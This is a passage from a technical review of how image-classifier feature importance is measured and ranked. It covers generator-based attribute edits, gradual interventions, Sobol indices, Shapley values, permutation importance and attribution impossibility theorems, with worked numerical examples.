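The reconstructions are photographs passed through the generator with their captions unchanged. Accuracy on them is almost the same as on the originals, so passing a picture through the generator doesn't by itself cause many errors. The targeted edits lower accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points.

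The drop in accuracy measures how hard the edited pictures are, but it is a coarse measure of sensitivity because an edit can also help the classifier. For example, one photograph showed a boy hanging from a bar in a snowy playground, and ResNet-50's top answer was "ski". Removing the snow raised the probability of the correct answer, "horizontal bar", from 14% to 68%. In overall accuracy, a correction like this offsets an error on another picture. Prabhu and colleagues therefore compared the five kinds of edit by the absolute change in the probability of the correct class. Background edits had the largest effect, followed by edits to the type of picture.

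The ranking of the classifiers by sensitivity also depends on which output is recorded. ResNet-50 was the most sensitive of the four when measured by absolute change in probability, but CLIP was the most sensitive and ResNet-50 third when measured by lost accuracy.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from edited pictures that no longer match their labels. When 15 people examined 50 edited pictures, they judged that the original label still fitted 95% of them. If about 5% of the edited pictures are mislabelled, even a perfect classifier would lose up to five percentage points. Fifty pictures are too few for a precise correction, but the possible error is about as large as the measured drop for some classifiers.

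### Editing in small steps

The three methods so far compare an original with an edited version. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, produced a series of versions in which the attribute changes gradually. They illustrate why this could matter with an age classifier, which may predict an older age as a young person's brown hair turns grey. When the hair becomes completely white, the classifier may predict a younger age again, because platinum blonde is fashionable among young people. Comparing only the brown and white hair would therefore show no effect.

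They made the series with an image editor that follows written instructions such as "change the fur color to black". At each step, the editor predicts the noise to remove twice, with and without the instruction, and combines the two:

combined prediction = prediction without the instruction + s × (prediction with it − prediction without it).

The number s is the guidance scale. Raising it makes the editor follow the instruction more closely, so a gradually rising scale should turn pale fur gradually darker. Penzel and Denzler ran the classifier on every version, estimated the slope of its output at each one, and averaged the sizes of the slopes:

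score = (1/n) × sum over the n versions of |change in output per step|.

A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two versions, the score is the absolute difference between their outputs.

They tested this on three classifiers that tell cats from dogs, one trained on ordinary photographs, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. Tests on real photographs confirmed that the last two had learned the colour bias. The classifier trained on dark cats and light dogs was right 93.9% of the time on pictures with the same colour pattern and 45.8% when the pattern was reversed. The one trained on ordinary photographs scored 92.5% and 89.2% on the same two sets.

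The table gives the scores for one pale dog, whose fur or background the editor darkened. It also gives the average fur score for all the dark-furred cats in the test set, whose fur the editor lightened.

| Classifier | Fur, one dog | Did the prediction change? | Background, one dog | Fur, all dark cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | 0.0015 |
| Trained on dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | 0.0047 |
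| Trained on light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | 0.0031 |

Fur scores at least 16 times as high as background for all three classifiers. The ranking is therefore the same for a classifier that depends heavily on fur colour and for one that recognises the animal almost equally well whatever its colour. The classifiers' fur scores are also similar on this dog, but on the dark cats the biased classifiers' scores are two to three times as high as the unbiased one's.

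The three scores for the dog are close partly because the score adds up movement in both directions, so an output that wavers can score nearly as high as one that crosses from one class to the other. According to the supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, the guidance scale ran from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which makes 92 versions of the picture. Multiplying a score by 92 gives roughly the total movement in the classifier's output. For the biased classifiers this is about 1.0, equal to a full shift from "certainly a dog" to "certainly a cat". For the unbiased classifier it is 0.91, but that classifier never changed its prediction, so its output must have gone up and down while staying on the dog side of 0.5.

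Penzel and Denzler also tested a bias that can be varied without a generator. In a public archive of skin photographs, colourful patches often appear beside harmless moles, and a classifier can learn to treat the patch as a sign that the mole is harmless. They pasted patches into pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, and gradually increased the patches' opacity. Across four network types, the scores were between 0.00208 and 0.00531 for classifiers trained on biased data and between 0.00001 and 0.00061 for those trained on patch-free data. Within each type, the biased classifier's score was about 9 to more than 500 times higher. The scores separate the two groups much more clearly than they did for fur colour. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a pasted patch always appears where the experimenter puts it and doesn't change the rest of the picture, which probably helps.

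In the same paper, Penzel and Denzler also ranked explanation methods, separately from fur and background, by how well they predicted whether an edit would change a classifier's output. For the two biased cat-and-dog classifiers, their own score was right 84.3% and 82.2% of the time, while six attribution methods, including occlusion and LIME, were right between 56.5% and 67.7% of the time. The comparison favours their score because they calculated it from the classifier's outputs during the edit, which already contain the change to be predicted, while the attribution methods had to rely on differences between two heatmaps.

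### Why a significant effect may not be important

Every effect in the table on the dog is statistically significant at the 1% level, including the background score of 0.00006. Over 92 steps, that score adds up to a movement of about half a percentage point. Such a small effect can pass because of how the significance test works.

Penzel and Denzler test for significance by shuffling the outputs 10,000 times and recalculating the score each time. They call the original order significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled orders give a score as unusual as the original one. For example, if five versions of a picture produce the outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, neighbouring outputs differ by 0.1. In a shuffled order, such as 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, they differ by 0.275 on average. When 92 outputs rise smoothly, hardly any shuffle is as smooth, so the result is significant.

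Dividing all five outputs by 100 shrinks the differences between neighbours by a factor of 100 in the original order and in every shuffled order, so the share of shuffles that beat the original doesn't change. The p-value is therefore the same for an effect of 40 percentage points as for one of 0.4, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

Significance is also easy to obtain here. A trained classifier always gives the same output for the same picture, so no random variation hides a tiny effect. If the editor changes the picture smoothly, the output will usually change smoothly too. An experimenter can also make the test more sensitive by dividing the same edit into more steps, without changing the classifier or the attribute.

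The test can reject noise. Penzel and Denzler introduced it because an output that varies at random can score highly without depending systematically on the attribute. A significant result shows that the classifier's output is related to the order of the versions. It doesn't show that fur colour is the reason, because if the editor also reshapes the ears slightly at each step, the ears would produce an equally smooth series.

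A changed prediction is more informative here, since it occurred only in the two classifiers with a planted bias. But it doesn't measure importance either because, as with accuracy, a large fall in the score can leave the top answer unchanged, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses it. To judge whether an effect is large, a researcher needs a comparison, such as the same edit on a classifier known not to depend on the attribute. The unbiased cat-and-dog classifier provides only a rough comparison, because it wasn't trained to ignore fur.

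### Where the list of attributes comes from

Penzel and Denzler acknowledge that their method can test only properties that someone has already thought of. Researchers also sometimes leave out an attribute deliberately. CelebA has a label for "male", but Denton and colleagues decided not to edit that attribute because editing it would reinforce a narrow idea of what men and women look like.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues gives some idea of how much a short list of attributes can miss. When their search could combine five attributes (bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and a pointy nose), it reversed an age classifier's answer on 62% of images. Adding beards raised this to 72%, adding smiles to 87%, and adding lipstick to 91%. A search with more edits to choose from will find more ways to fool a classifier, but a ranking of the original five attributes would not have shown that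 smiling was worth testing.

In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025) generate the list of attributes with a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. Their method, DiffEx, gives the model sample pictures and prompts it for a hierarchy of attributes. For birds, the hierarchy divides into parts such as the beak and wings, then properties such as beak shape, then values such as "hooked". A diffusion-based editor changes these attributes in the images.

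Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx scores the broad groups first, keeps a few of the highest, and searches only within those. It keeps a more specific combination if it scores higher than the one it came from. This search can miss an influential attribute if its group scores poorly as a whole. Attributes can also have a larger effect together than separately. Kazimi and colleagues show a face on which changing only the lip colour or only the eye makeup barely affected the classifier's age score, while changing both shifted it considerably towards younger.

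DiffEx scores an attribute by the absolute difference between the average logit of the edited images and the average logit of the originals. Because the absolute value is taken after averaging, increases on some images and decreases on others cancel, as they do in a signed mean. One attribute DiffEx found for a cat-and-dog classifier was a collar, which someone listing the differences between cats and dogs from memory might well have left out. The collar made the classifier more likely to answer "dog", and Kazimi and colleagues suspect that more of the dogs than the cats in the training photographs wore one.

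Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, reversed the order of the work by finding influential changes first and naming them afterwards. Their system, Detect, works with the thousands of individual settings, called channels, that control StyleGAN's pictures. For each generated picture, it does the following:

1. It estimates how strongly each channel affects the classifier's logit and keeps those with the largest estimates.
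2. It changes each of these channels by a fixed amount, generates the new picture and runs the classifier.
3. It keeps the channels that change the logit by more than a set threshold.
4. A vision-language model compares the pictures, describes what changed and decides whether it is relevant to the task.

If the changed attribute is irrelevant to the target, as eyebrows are to the presence of glasses, the system labels it spurious. Chen and colleagues' definition requires only one pair of pictures with a large enough effect. This rule is sensible for finding faults, but it produces a list of possible faults and doesn't rank attributes by their typical influence. In the researchers' tests, fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tended to depend on local details that occur with the target, while transformers trained with weaker supervision tended to depend on global properties such as the surroundings.

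Prabhu and colleagues also found attributes after the fact, by grouping similar caption edits and looking for groups with large effects. Changing a car into a bus altered ResNet-50's probability for "seat belt" by 31 percentage points on average, even though the vehicle was barely visible. Changing the colours around a howler monkey altered its probability for the monkey by 40 points. They acknowledge that captions leave out whatever is hard to express in words. Detect can pick up a change that a caption would miss, but only if StyleGAN has a channel for it and the vision-language model describes it correctly.

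### When an edit changes something else

In photographs of celebrities, heavy makeup often goes with long hair and rarely with a beard, so a generator trained on them learns these attributes together. When Denton and colleagues moved along the generator's makeup direction, hair style and colour often changed too, and sometimes a beard appeared or disappeared. The effect they recorded under "makeup" is therefore the combined effect of everything that changed.

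An edit that also changes a second attribute can alter the ranking as well as the individual scores. Suppose longer hair raises a smiling score by 0.10 and makeup alone raises it by 0.02. If the makeup edit also lengthens the hair and the two effects add up, the edit raises the score by 0.12. Makeup then ranks above hair, although the longer hair accounts for 0.10 of that increase.

Denton and colleagues tried to limit the problem by choosing photographs for each direction so that the groups with and without the attribute had equal shares of smiling faces and of faces labelled "male". The mouths in the edited pictures looked nearly unchanged to them, which matters most for testing a smile classifier, but the other attributes remained mixed. To check the generator, they took latent codes from pairs of faces classified as smiling and generated new faces from points in between, 98% of which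 were also classified as smiling. This shows that the classifier's output doesn't change erratically between neighbouring faces, but not that the makeup direction changes only makeup.

Denton and colleagues defined a second measure, with the same form as score sensitivity, to find out what people see in the edited pictures. A human rater, instead of the classifier, judges how much attribute B appears to change when the generator moves along the direction for attribute A. They left the study with human raters to future work.

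Luo and colleagues automated this check on 1,000 images, using CLIP in place of the human raters. For each edit, they recorded how much CLIP's scores for all the attributes changed. The largest changes were mostly in the attribute they meant to edit. The weakness of this check is that CLIP also supplied the edit directions. If CLIP associates lipstick with long hair, a lipstick edit may also add hair, and CLIP's scores may not show the hair as a separate change. Luo and colleagues say they presume CLIP is free of bias, which is a strong assumption about a network trained on existing pictures and captions.

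Human ratings of some of the other methods were mixed. In Prabhu and colleagues' survey, respondents gave the edits 4.5 out of 5 for making only relevant changes. But the researchers report that changing "woman" to "lifeguard" sometimes also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles, and that changing "people" to "athletes" sometimes changed a person's apparent race. They inspected all 781 edited images and removed eight more with problems of this kind. In Kazimi and colleagues' user study, edits scored lower for disentanglement, meaning how well an edit leaves other attributes alone, than for edit quality (3.16 against 3.39 for birds and 3.20 against 3.66 for faces).

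Chen and colleagues chose StyleGAN's channels partly because of a published disentanglement score of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for another of its internal representations. The channels are still imperfectly disentangled, so edits can have small side effects. If an edit clearly changes something relevant, such as removing a pair of glasses, they treat it as a glasses edit and ignore slight changes to the eyebrows or shading. This rule is practical, but how large a change looks to a person is a poor guide to its effect on a classifier, and one of their own examples is a glasses classifier that reacted to eyebrows.

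It isn't always obvious which changes are side effects of an edit. When Denton and colleagues made faces look older, hair often turned grey or disappeared, which they consider appropriate because it is part of looking older. But someone testing whether a classifier responds to wrinkles would have to treat the same grey hair as a side effect. An attribute's name has to be specific enough to make clear which changes it covers before anyone can judge whether an edit changed anything else.

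### Traces of the editor

An edited image can also contain artefacts, such as smeared textures, that don't correspond to any attribute. Luo and colleagues asked 34 people to tell their edited images from real ones. For animals, the two groups of participants were right 51.3% and 50.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For human faces, they were right 62.1% and 71.8% of the time, so the face edits left traces that people could often detect, and a classifier may respond to them too.

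The reconstructions in *LANCE* only partly control for this, because reconstructing an image is easier than editing it. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, the reconstructions were 13.6 from the originals and the edited images were 55.4. Part of the larger distance comes from the intended change of content, but some could come from artefacts that appear only when the generator has to produce new content, and the reconstructions can't rule these out.

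Penzel and Denzler's image editor sometimes failed outright when told to darken or brighten the background and keep the fur colour unchanged. In one picture the animal changed but the background hardly did, and in another both changed. The researchers suspect that such instructions were rare in the editor's training data. For a further test on ten dogs and ten cats, they replaced the editor with a simple filter that darkened or brightened pixels near the edges of the picture. At the strongest settings, the unbiased classifier called some of the dogs cats, which they think happened because the filter had reached the animals.

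They conclude that a person still has to inspect the edits. Inspection would catch a swapped animal but probably not a faint texture. Changing the object physically, where possible, avoids the generator. To test how a CLIP model responds to orientation, Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus as they rotated on a turntable. CLIP matched the toys to their correct labels best when they stood side-on. Most attributes, such as the colour of a live dog, can't be changed physically and still require an image editor.

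### Edits of unequal strength

Even with perfectly clean edits, an attribute's rank depends on how much the edit changed it as well as how strongly the classifier responds to it. Suppose one edit turns black fur completely white and changes the output by 0.30, while another shifts eye colour by a fifth of its full range and changes the output by 0.10. Fur ranks first, but if the output changes in proportion to the shift in eye colour, a full-range shift would change it by 0.50 and eye colour would rank first.

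The methods set the strength of their edits in different ways:

| Method | Strength of the edit | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Denton and colleagues | Same distance along every attribute's direction | Signed mean |
| Luo and colleagues | Most damaging distance, up to a cap | Mean absolute change |
| Prabhu and colleagues | Tuned separately for each edit | Lost accuracy, or mean absolute change in probability |
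| Penzel and Denzler | Rising guidance scale | Mean absolute change per step |
| Kazimi and colleagues | Adjusted for each type of image | Absolute difference between averages |
| Chen and colleagues | Same step size for every channel | None; flags any change above a threshold |

None of these puts different attributes on a common scale. Denton and colleagues fix the distance between latent codes, but the same distance might turn dark hair blond while barely thickening the eyebrows. Prabhu and colleagues found that a large change, such as a new background, needs a different editor setting from a small one. They select the setting automatically, based on how well the change in the image matches the change in the caption. This makes edits more likely to succeed, but replacing the background still changes the image much more than changing a swimming cap from silver to yellow.

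The same instruction can also work differently on different images. Penzel and Denzler used identical settings on several animals and found that the fur changed colour early in the series for some and late for others. When they selected ten dark cats and verified every edit, the fur scores were 0.0064 for the unbiased classifier and 0.0121 and 0.0108 for the biased ones, about two and a half to four times the averages over all dark cats. The researchers take the higher scores as a sign that verified edits improve the measurement, though ten selected pictures may not be typical. Failed edits pull an average towards zero. If fur edits succeed on every image and ear edits on only a third, an ear effect of the same true size will appear a third as large, and the ranking will partly reflect how reliably the editor changes each attribute.

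Editing errors are hard to correct for afterwards because they can bias the measured effect in either direction. In *LANCE*, background edits had the largest effect of the five kinds, but raters gave them the lowest mark for carrying out the requested change, 3.3 out of 5 compared with 4.1 for adjectives. If the edits were incomplete, the true effect of backgrounds would be even larger than measured. But Prabhu and colleagues attribute the low mark to edits that sometimes altered the wrong region, and if that region contained the object, the measured effect is too large.

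A researcher could ask raters how much each attribute appears to change, then divide its effect on the classifier by their rating. This would make the results for fur and eye colour comparable if the classifier's response were proportional to the visible change. For an attribute like the greying hair, where the response rises and then falls, the result would still depend on how far the edit went.

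## Is there a single correct ranking to recover?

The same features can have several correct rankings, because "important" has several reasonable definitions under which the order can differ. This would be true even if an experimenter knew exactly how a classifier computed its score and could remove any feature cleanly, so that unrealistic fillings and unreliable edits were no longer practical obstacles.

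### Two eyes and a set of whiskers

A simple cat classifier might start each image at a score of 0.1, add 0.8 if at least one eye is visible, and add another 0.1 if the whiskers are visible. It would label the image "cat" if the score is above 0.5. A full face would score 1.0.

Like the beak and the tail in the earlier examples, either eye can substitute for the other, so hiding one leaves the score at 1.0. Hiding the whiskers lowers it to 0.9. One-at-a-time removal therefore ranks the whiskers first and the eyes joint last. But hiding both eyes lowers the score to 0.2 and changes the classifier's answer, which hiding the whiskers can never do.

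Starting from a blank picture gives the opposite ranking. Revealing one eye raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, while revealing the whiskers raises it only to 0.2. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed. An eye contributes 0.8 if it is revealed before the other eye and nothing if it is revealed after, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

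| Definition of importance | Each eye | Whiskers | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when hidden from the full face | 0 | 0.1 | Whiskers |
| Rise in score when added to a blank picture | 0.8 | 0.1 | Eyes |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.1 | Eyes |

All three rows are exact. The first shows whether the classifier needs a feature, and the second shows how well it performs with that feature alone.

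*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) defines a similar pair of measures for attributes of generated faces. An attribute's necessity is the probability that removing it would make the answer negative, among images that have the attribute and get a positive answer. Its sufficiency is the probability that adding it would make the answer positive, among images that lack it and get a negative answer.

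These two measures can also rank features in opposite orders. For example, a classifier might label a picture "kingfisher" if the bird's name is printed in the corner, or if the beak and wings are both visible. The name appears in 10% of pictures, and the beak and wings are each visible in 90%, all independently.

| Feature | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Printed name | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Beak | 0.89 | 0.90 |

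Adding the name always makes the classifier answer "kingfisher". Removing it rarely changes the answer, because 81% of the pictures that have it also show the beak and the wings. Someone looking for shortcuts that could fool the classifier would want the name ranked first, while someone asking what its positive answers usually depend on would want the beak first.

### Sobol indices

The removal effects in the first table are local. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are a global alternative. All the features vary at random and independently, and the indices divide up the resulting variance in the score. Each feature has two indices:

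first-order index = variance of (average score given this feature) / variance of the score

total index = average of (variance of the score given all the other features) / variance of the score.

The first-order index is the share of the variance that the feature explains by itself. The total index adds every interaction that involves the feature, so it can't be smaller.

The difference is greatest for an exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. For example, a classifier that detects cars with a broken headlight could score 1 if exactly one headlight is lit and 0 otherwise. If each headlight is lit with probability 1/2, independently of the other, the score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 1/2 and its variance is 1/4.

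The average score is 1/2 whether the left headlight is lit or unlit, because the right one is equally likely to be either. The average doesn't vary, so the first-order index is 0 / (1/4) = 0. The total index uses the variance that remains when the right headlight is fixed. The score still switches between 0 and 1 with the left one, so this variance is 1/4 whether the right headlight is lit or not. The total index is therefore (1/4) / (1/4) = 1.

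By symmetry, the right headlight also has indices of 0 and 1. All of the variance in the output comes from the interaction between the two headlights, and neither explains any of it alone. The total indices add up to 2 because each one counts the whole interaction.

For features that are on or off with equal probability, the indices are closely related to the aggregation rules for effects. Write D for the change in score when the feature switches on, which may depend on the other features. Then

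first-order index = (mean of D)² / (4 × variance of the score)

total index = mean of D² / (4 × variance of the score).

In the headlights example, D is +1 when the other light is off and −1 when it is on, so its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1. A first-order index, like a signed mean, can therefore miss a feature because its positive and negative effects cancel.

The indices also depend on how often the experimenter hides each feature. This table shows the cat classifier's indices when each feature is hidden independently half the time and when each is hidden independently a tenth of the time.

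| Features hidden | Eye, first-order | Whiskers, first-order | Eye, total | Whiskers, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| A tenth of the time | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

When features are rarely hidden, the other eye is usually visible, so hiding one eye seldom matters by itself. The eye's first-order index falls below that of the whiskers, while its total index stays well above theirs. The classifier is the same in both rows, so an experimenter who reports a Sobol ranking has to state which index they used and how often they hid features.

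### The Sobol attribution method

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, adapted the indices to photographs. Their motivation was redundancy, such as that between an eye and the mouth in a picture of a face. Their method estimates the total index of each region in a grid of 11 × 11 = 121 regions:

1. Draw two sets of 32 masks, A and B. Each mask gives every region a number between 0 and 1, which sets how far the region fades towards a baseline such as black. The numbers come from a sequence designed to cover the possible combinations more evenly than random draws would.
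2. For each region, copy the masks in A but take that region's numbers from B.
3. Apply all the masks to the photograph and run the classifier on the results.
4. For each region, average the squared difference in score between the masks in A and their altered copies, halve it, and divide by the variance of the scores under A.

Only one region differs between a mask and its altered copy, so the squared difference measures that region's influence while the others are partly faded. The squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance, so it must be halved. The procedure takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the classifier, about half of the 8,000 that Fel and colleagues used for RISE.

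They compared methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by deletion score, which summarises the deletion curve, with grey as the baseline. Lower scores are better. On a ResNet-50, the total index scored 0.121, RISE 0.127 and occlusion 0.350. Ranking regions by first-order index instead gave 0.170, so interactions between regions do seem to matter in real classifiers. Occlusion's score is harder to interpret because it is worse than the 0.235 obtained by removing pixels in random order. Redundancy could make occlusion uninformative but wouldn't obviously make it worse than random, so something else about the set-up probably contributed.

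The first-order index, which Fel and colleagues describe as an approximation to occlusion, is only a loose one. Occlusion hides a region and leaves the rest of the picture visible, whereas the index averages over pictures in which the rest is partly faded. In the cat example with features hidden half the time, occlusion ranks the eyes last and the first-order index ranks them first.

A total index also has no sign, so a region that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it. This is a problem in a photograph with several objects. Fel and colleagues propose multiplying the index by the sign of the region's occlusion effect. The signed version did better in three of four tests of whether the top-ranked pixel lay on the right object, but worse on the deletion score (0.145 for the same ResNet-50). For redundant features, it partly brings back the original problem. Occluding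 one of the cat's eyes has no effect, so the sign and the signed index are both zero. In a real network the effect would rarely be exactly zero, but a tiny effect could easily have the wrong sign.

On text, where the same method removes words, occlusion beat both Sobol versions. Fel and colleagues attribute this to their masks, which removed about half of each sentence. When the masks removed far fewer words, the Sobol results were about as good as occlusion's. The definition of importance that scores best on a deletion test can therefore depend on how much of the input is needed for a sensible answer.

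### Effects on the score and effects on accuracy

Permutation importance measures how much a classifier's accuracy depends on a feature. The experimenter shuffles the feature's values among the examples in a test set, leaves everything else in place, and records the drop in accuracy. This is easy in a spreadsheet, where each feature has its own column. With images, the experimenter needs a way, such as a generator, to transfer a feature like fur colour from one image to another.

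Shuffling can give a very different answer from measuring effects on the score. For example, suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by the difference between their logits, answering "cat" when the difference is positive. The animal's shape contributes 3 in the correct direction in the 80% of pictures that are clear, but only 0.5 in the 20% that are blurred. Brightness adds 1 if the picture is bright and subtracts 1 if it is dark. Half of the pictures are bright, regardless of the animal or the blur.

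Changing a picture from dark to bright always moves the difference by 2, so brightness affects every score. The classifier gets all the clear pictures right. On the blurred ones, its answer follows the brightness, so it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 90%. Shuffling the brightness changes the answer on 10% of the pictures. On average, half of those changes turn a right answer into a wrong one and half do the reverse, so the expected accuracy is still 90%.

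Shuffling a feature leaves any classifier's probability of a correct answer unchanged if the feature is independent of the label and the other features taken together. Let Z be the feature and U be the label together with all the other features. Shuffling replaces Z with Z′, the value from another picture. Z′ has the same distribution as Z and is also independent of U, so (U, Z′) has the same distribution as (U, Z). Whether an answer is correct depends only on this pair, so the probability of a correct answer stays the same, although accuracy on a particular test set may go up or down by chance.

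The condition "taken together" is essential. Suppose the true label in the headlight example is whether exactly one headlight is lit. The left headlight is independent of the label and of the right headlight individually, but the label and the right headlight together determine it. Shuffling the left headlight reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%.

Zero permutation importance doesn't mean the classifier would do equally well without the feature, either. If brightness were set to a neutral value that contributes nothing, the shape would decide how every blurred picture is classified, and accuracy would rise to 100%. Brightness is therefore influential when measured by its effect on the score, irrelevant when measured by permutation, and harmful when measured by removal. A researcher checking whether lighting affects the output needs the first measure, and one deciding whether to standardise the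 lighting needs the last.

Shapley values can also measure performance instead of the score. Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance over a whole dataset among its features, using each example's loss in place of the model's output. They warn that even a high SAGE value isn't automatically a reason to keep a feature when choosing a smaller set, because the best set depends on how well the features work together.

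### Features that usually occur together

In real pictures, features are rarely independent. If birds with pale wings usually have pale beaks, an experimenter can change the wings alone or let the beak change with them, as it normally would. Sarpong and Commey describe these choices as two meanings of a feature's absence. The marginal version replaces the absent features without regard to the remaining ones, while the conditional version averages over the values the absent features would normally take given the remaining ones. The two are equivalent only when the features are independent.

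The choice can change the ranking. Suppose a classifier's score is 1 for a pale beak and 0 for a dark one, plus 0.3 if the background is green. The classifier doesn't use the wings, but 90% of pale-winged birds have pale beaks, compared with 10% of dark-winged birds. Half of the birds have pale wings, and the background is independent of wing and beak color.

| Feature | Changed alone | Changed with what accompanies it |
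|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Background | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wings | 0 | 0.8 |

Changing each feature on its own ranks the wings last, which correctly describes the classifier's calculation. If the aim is to find out what the classifier uses, a method that gives 0.8 to an ignored feature is misleading.

One argument for changing features together is that it avoids distribution shift from combinations that don't occur, such as pale wings with a dark beak if no real bird has both. The 0.8 is also the right number for someone who wants to know how differently the classifier treats pale-winged and dark-winged birds in practice. People who audit outcomes for groups often ask this kind of question, and the harm to a group is the same whether the classifier responds to the group's defining attribute or to a correlated one.

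The same issue arises with image editors. When Denton and colleagues added makeup to a face and a beard disappeared, they counted this as a flaw in the edit. Alipour and colleagues plan their edits with a network that also lets other attributes change, but they present this as an advantage because the results are more realistic. Both positions are defensible, but changing one attribute alone measures something different from changing it along with others. A ranking that uses the first kind of edit for some attributes and the second for others has no clear meaning.

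Correlation is also a problem for Sobol indices because, as Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) explain in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, the usual division of variance is invalid when the inputs are dependent. One alternative is Shapley effects, which divide the variance by the Shapley rule and always add up to the total. Each of the two headlights would get half. The Sobol attribution method avoids the problem by choosing how much to fade each region independently, but its indices then describe how the classifier responds to artificial masks, not to how real pictures vary.

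Correlated features can also make rankings differ between classifiers. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking can simultaneously be faithful to each model, unchanged by retraining, and complete (ordering every pair of features). If wings and beak are equally informative, one training run may produce a classifier that relies more on the wings, and another run one that relies more on the beak. Faithful rankings of the two classifiers would then differ. The argument is sound but close to true by definition, and it concerns retraining, so a single fixed classifier can still have a faithful, complete ranking under a chosen definition. It is a good reason not to present one classifier's ranking as a fact about birds or about the training data.

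### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A better-known result concerns a single classifier. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its importance scores add up to the classifier's score for the image minus its average score over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the classifier simply adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the importance it would get from its own function alone.

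SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, has both properties. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the classifier's gradient along a path from the baseline to the image, also has them under mild smoothness conditions.

The theorem concerns whether someone who sees only a feature's importance score can work out how the classifier responds to small changes in that feature. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously within a small range around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the set of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally satisfy this last assumption.

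Under these assumptions, any importance score is compatible with any local behaviour. For example, suppose the feature is the brightness of a beak, which is 0.5 in the photograph and 0.1 in the baseline. One classifier outputs 0.8 for every brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.2 at the baseline. A second classifier's output rises from 0.6 to 1.0 over the same range, passing through 0.8 at 0.5, and is also 0.2 at the baseline. A complete method gives the beak an importance of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in both cases, though only the second classifier's output changes when the brightness in the photograph changes slightly.

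Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in terms of hypothesis tests. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a classifier that responds to the feature, and specificity is the worst-case probability of clearing one that doesn't. For any test based only on a complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem rules out a guaranteed inference from the importance score to local behaviour. Caraker and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both.

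Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case result doesn't show how the methods perform on ordinary networks. On three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at detecting which pixels the output was sensitive to and at predicting whether raising a pixel's value would raise the output. Three methods outside the theorem's scope, including LIME, did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. The researchers treated single pixels as features and changed them by up to 10% of their range, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of hiding a whole beak.

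One-at-a-time perturbation with a fixed baseline is linear. If the classifier adds up a separate function of each feature, replacing one feature changes only the output of that feature's function. But the method isn't complete. In the cat example, the effects of 0, 0 and 0.1 add up to 0.1, while the full face scores 0.9 more than the blank picture. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't apply.

The theorem's conclusion also applies to one-at-a-time removal whenever someone uses the effect to infer how the classifier responds to small changes. The proof needs only classifiers that add up separate functions, and on those classifiers one-at-a-time effects do add up to the required total. For example, replacing the beak's brightness with the baseline lowers the score by 0.6 for both beak classifiers, so a removal effect can't distinguish them either.

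The effect is still an exact measure of what happens when the baseline replaces the beak. The error comes from using it to answer a different question. Faithfulness tests can disagree for a similar reason, since each uses its own definition of importance.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then answering it directly by running the classifier many times. To find out whether a feature matters locally, the experimenter tries n random values in the range and checks whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the range has width δ and the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with probability at least

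1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give 92%. If the output could change a hundred times as fast, reaching 90% would take 575 runs. The number of runs needed also rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels and L = 1, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000.

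## Why can an average over images give an unstable ranking?

A dataset ranking can change even when the classifier, the edits and the definition of importance stay the same, because the experimenter averages over a limited sample of images. A few images are enough to rank a feature that has a similar effect on every image. But many features raise the score on some images and lower it on others, or have a large effect on a few images and none on most. Their rank depends on which images are in the sample and on the aggregation rule.

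### Three attributes on ten images

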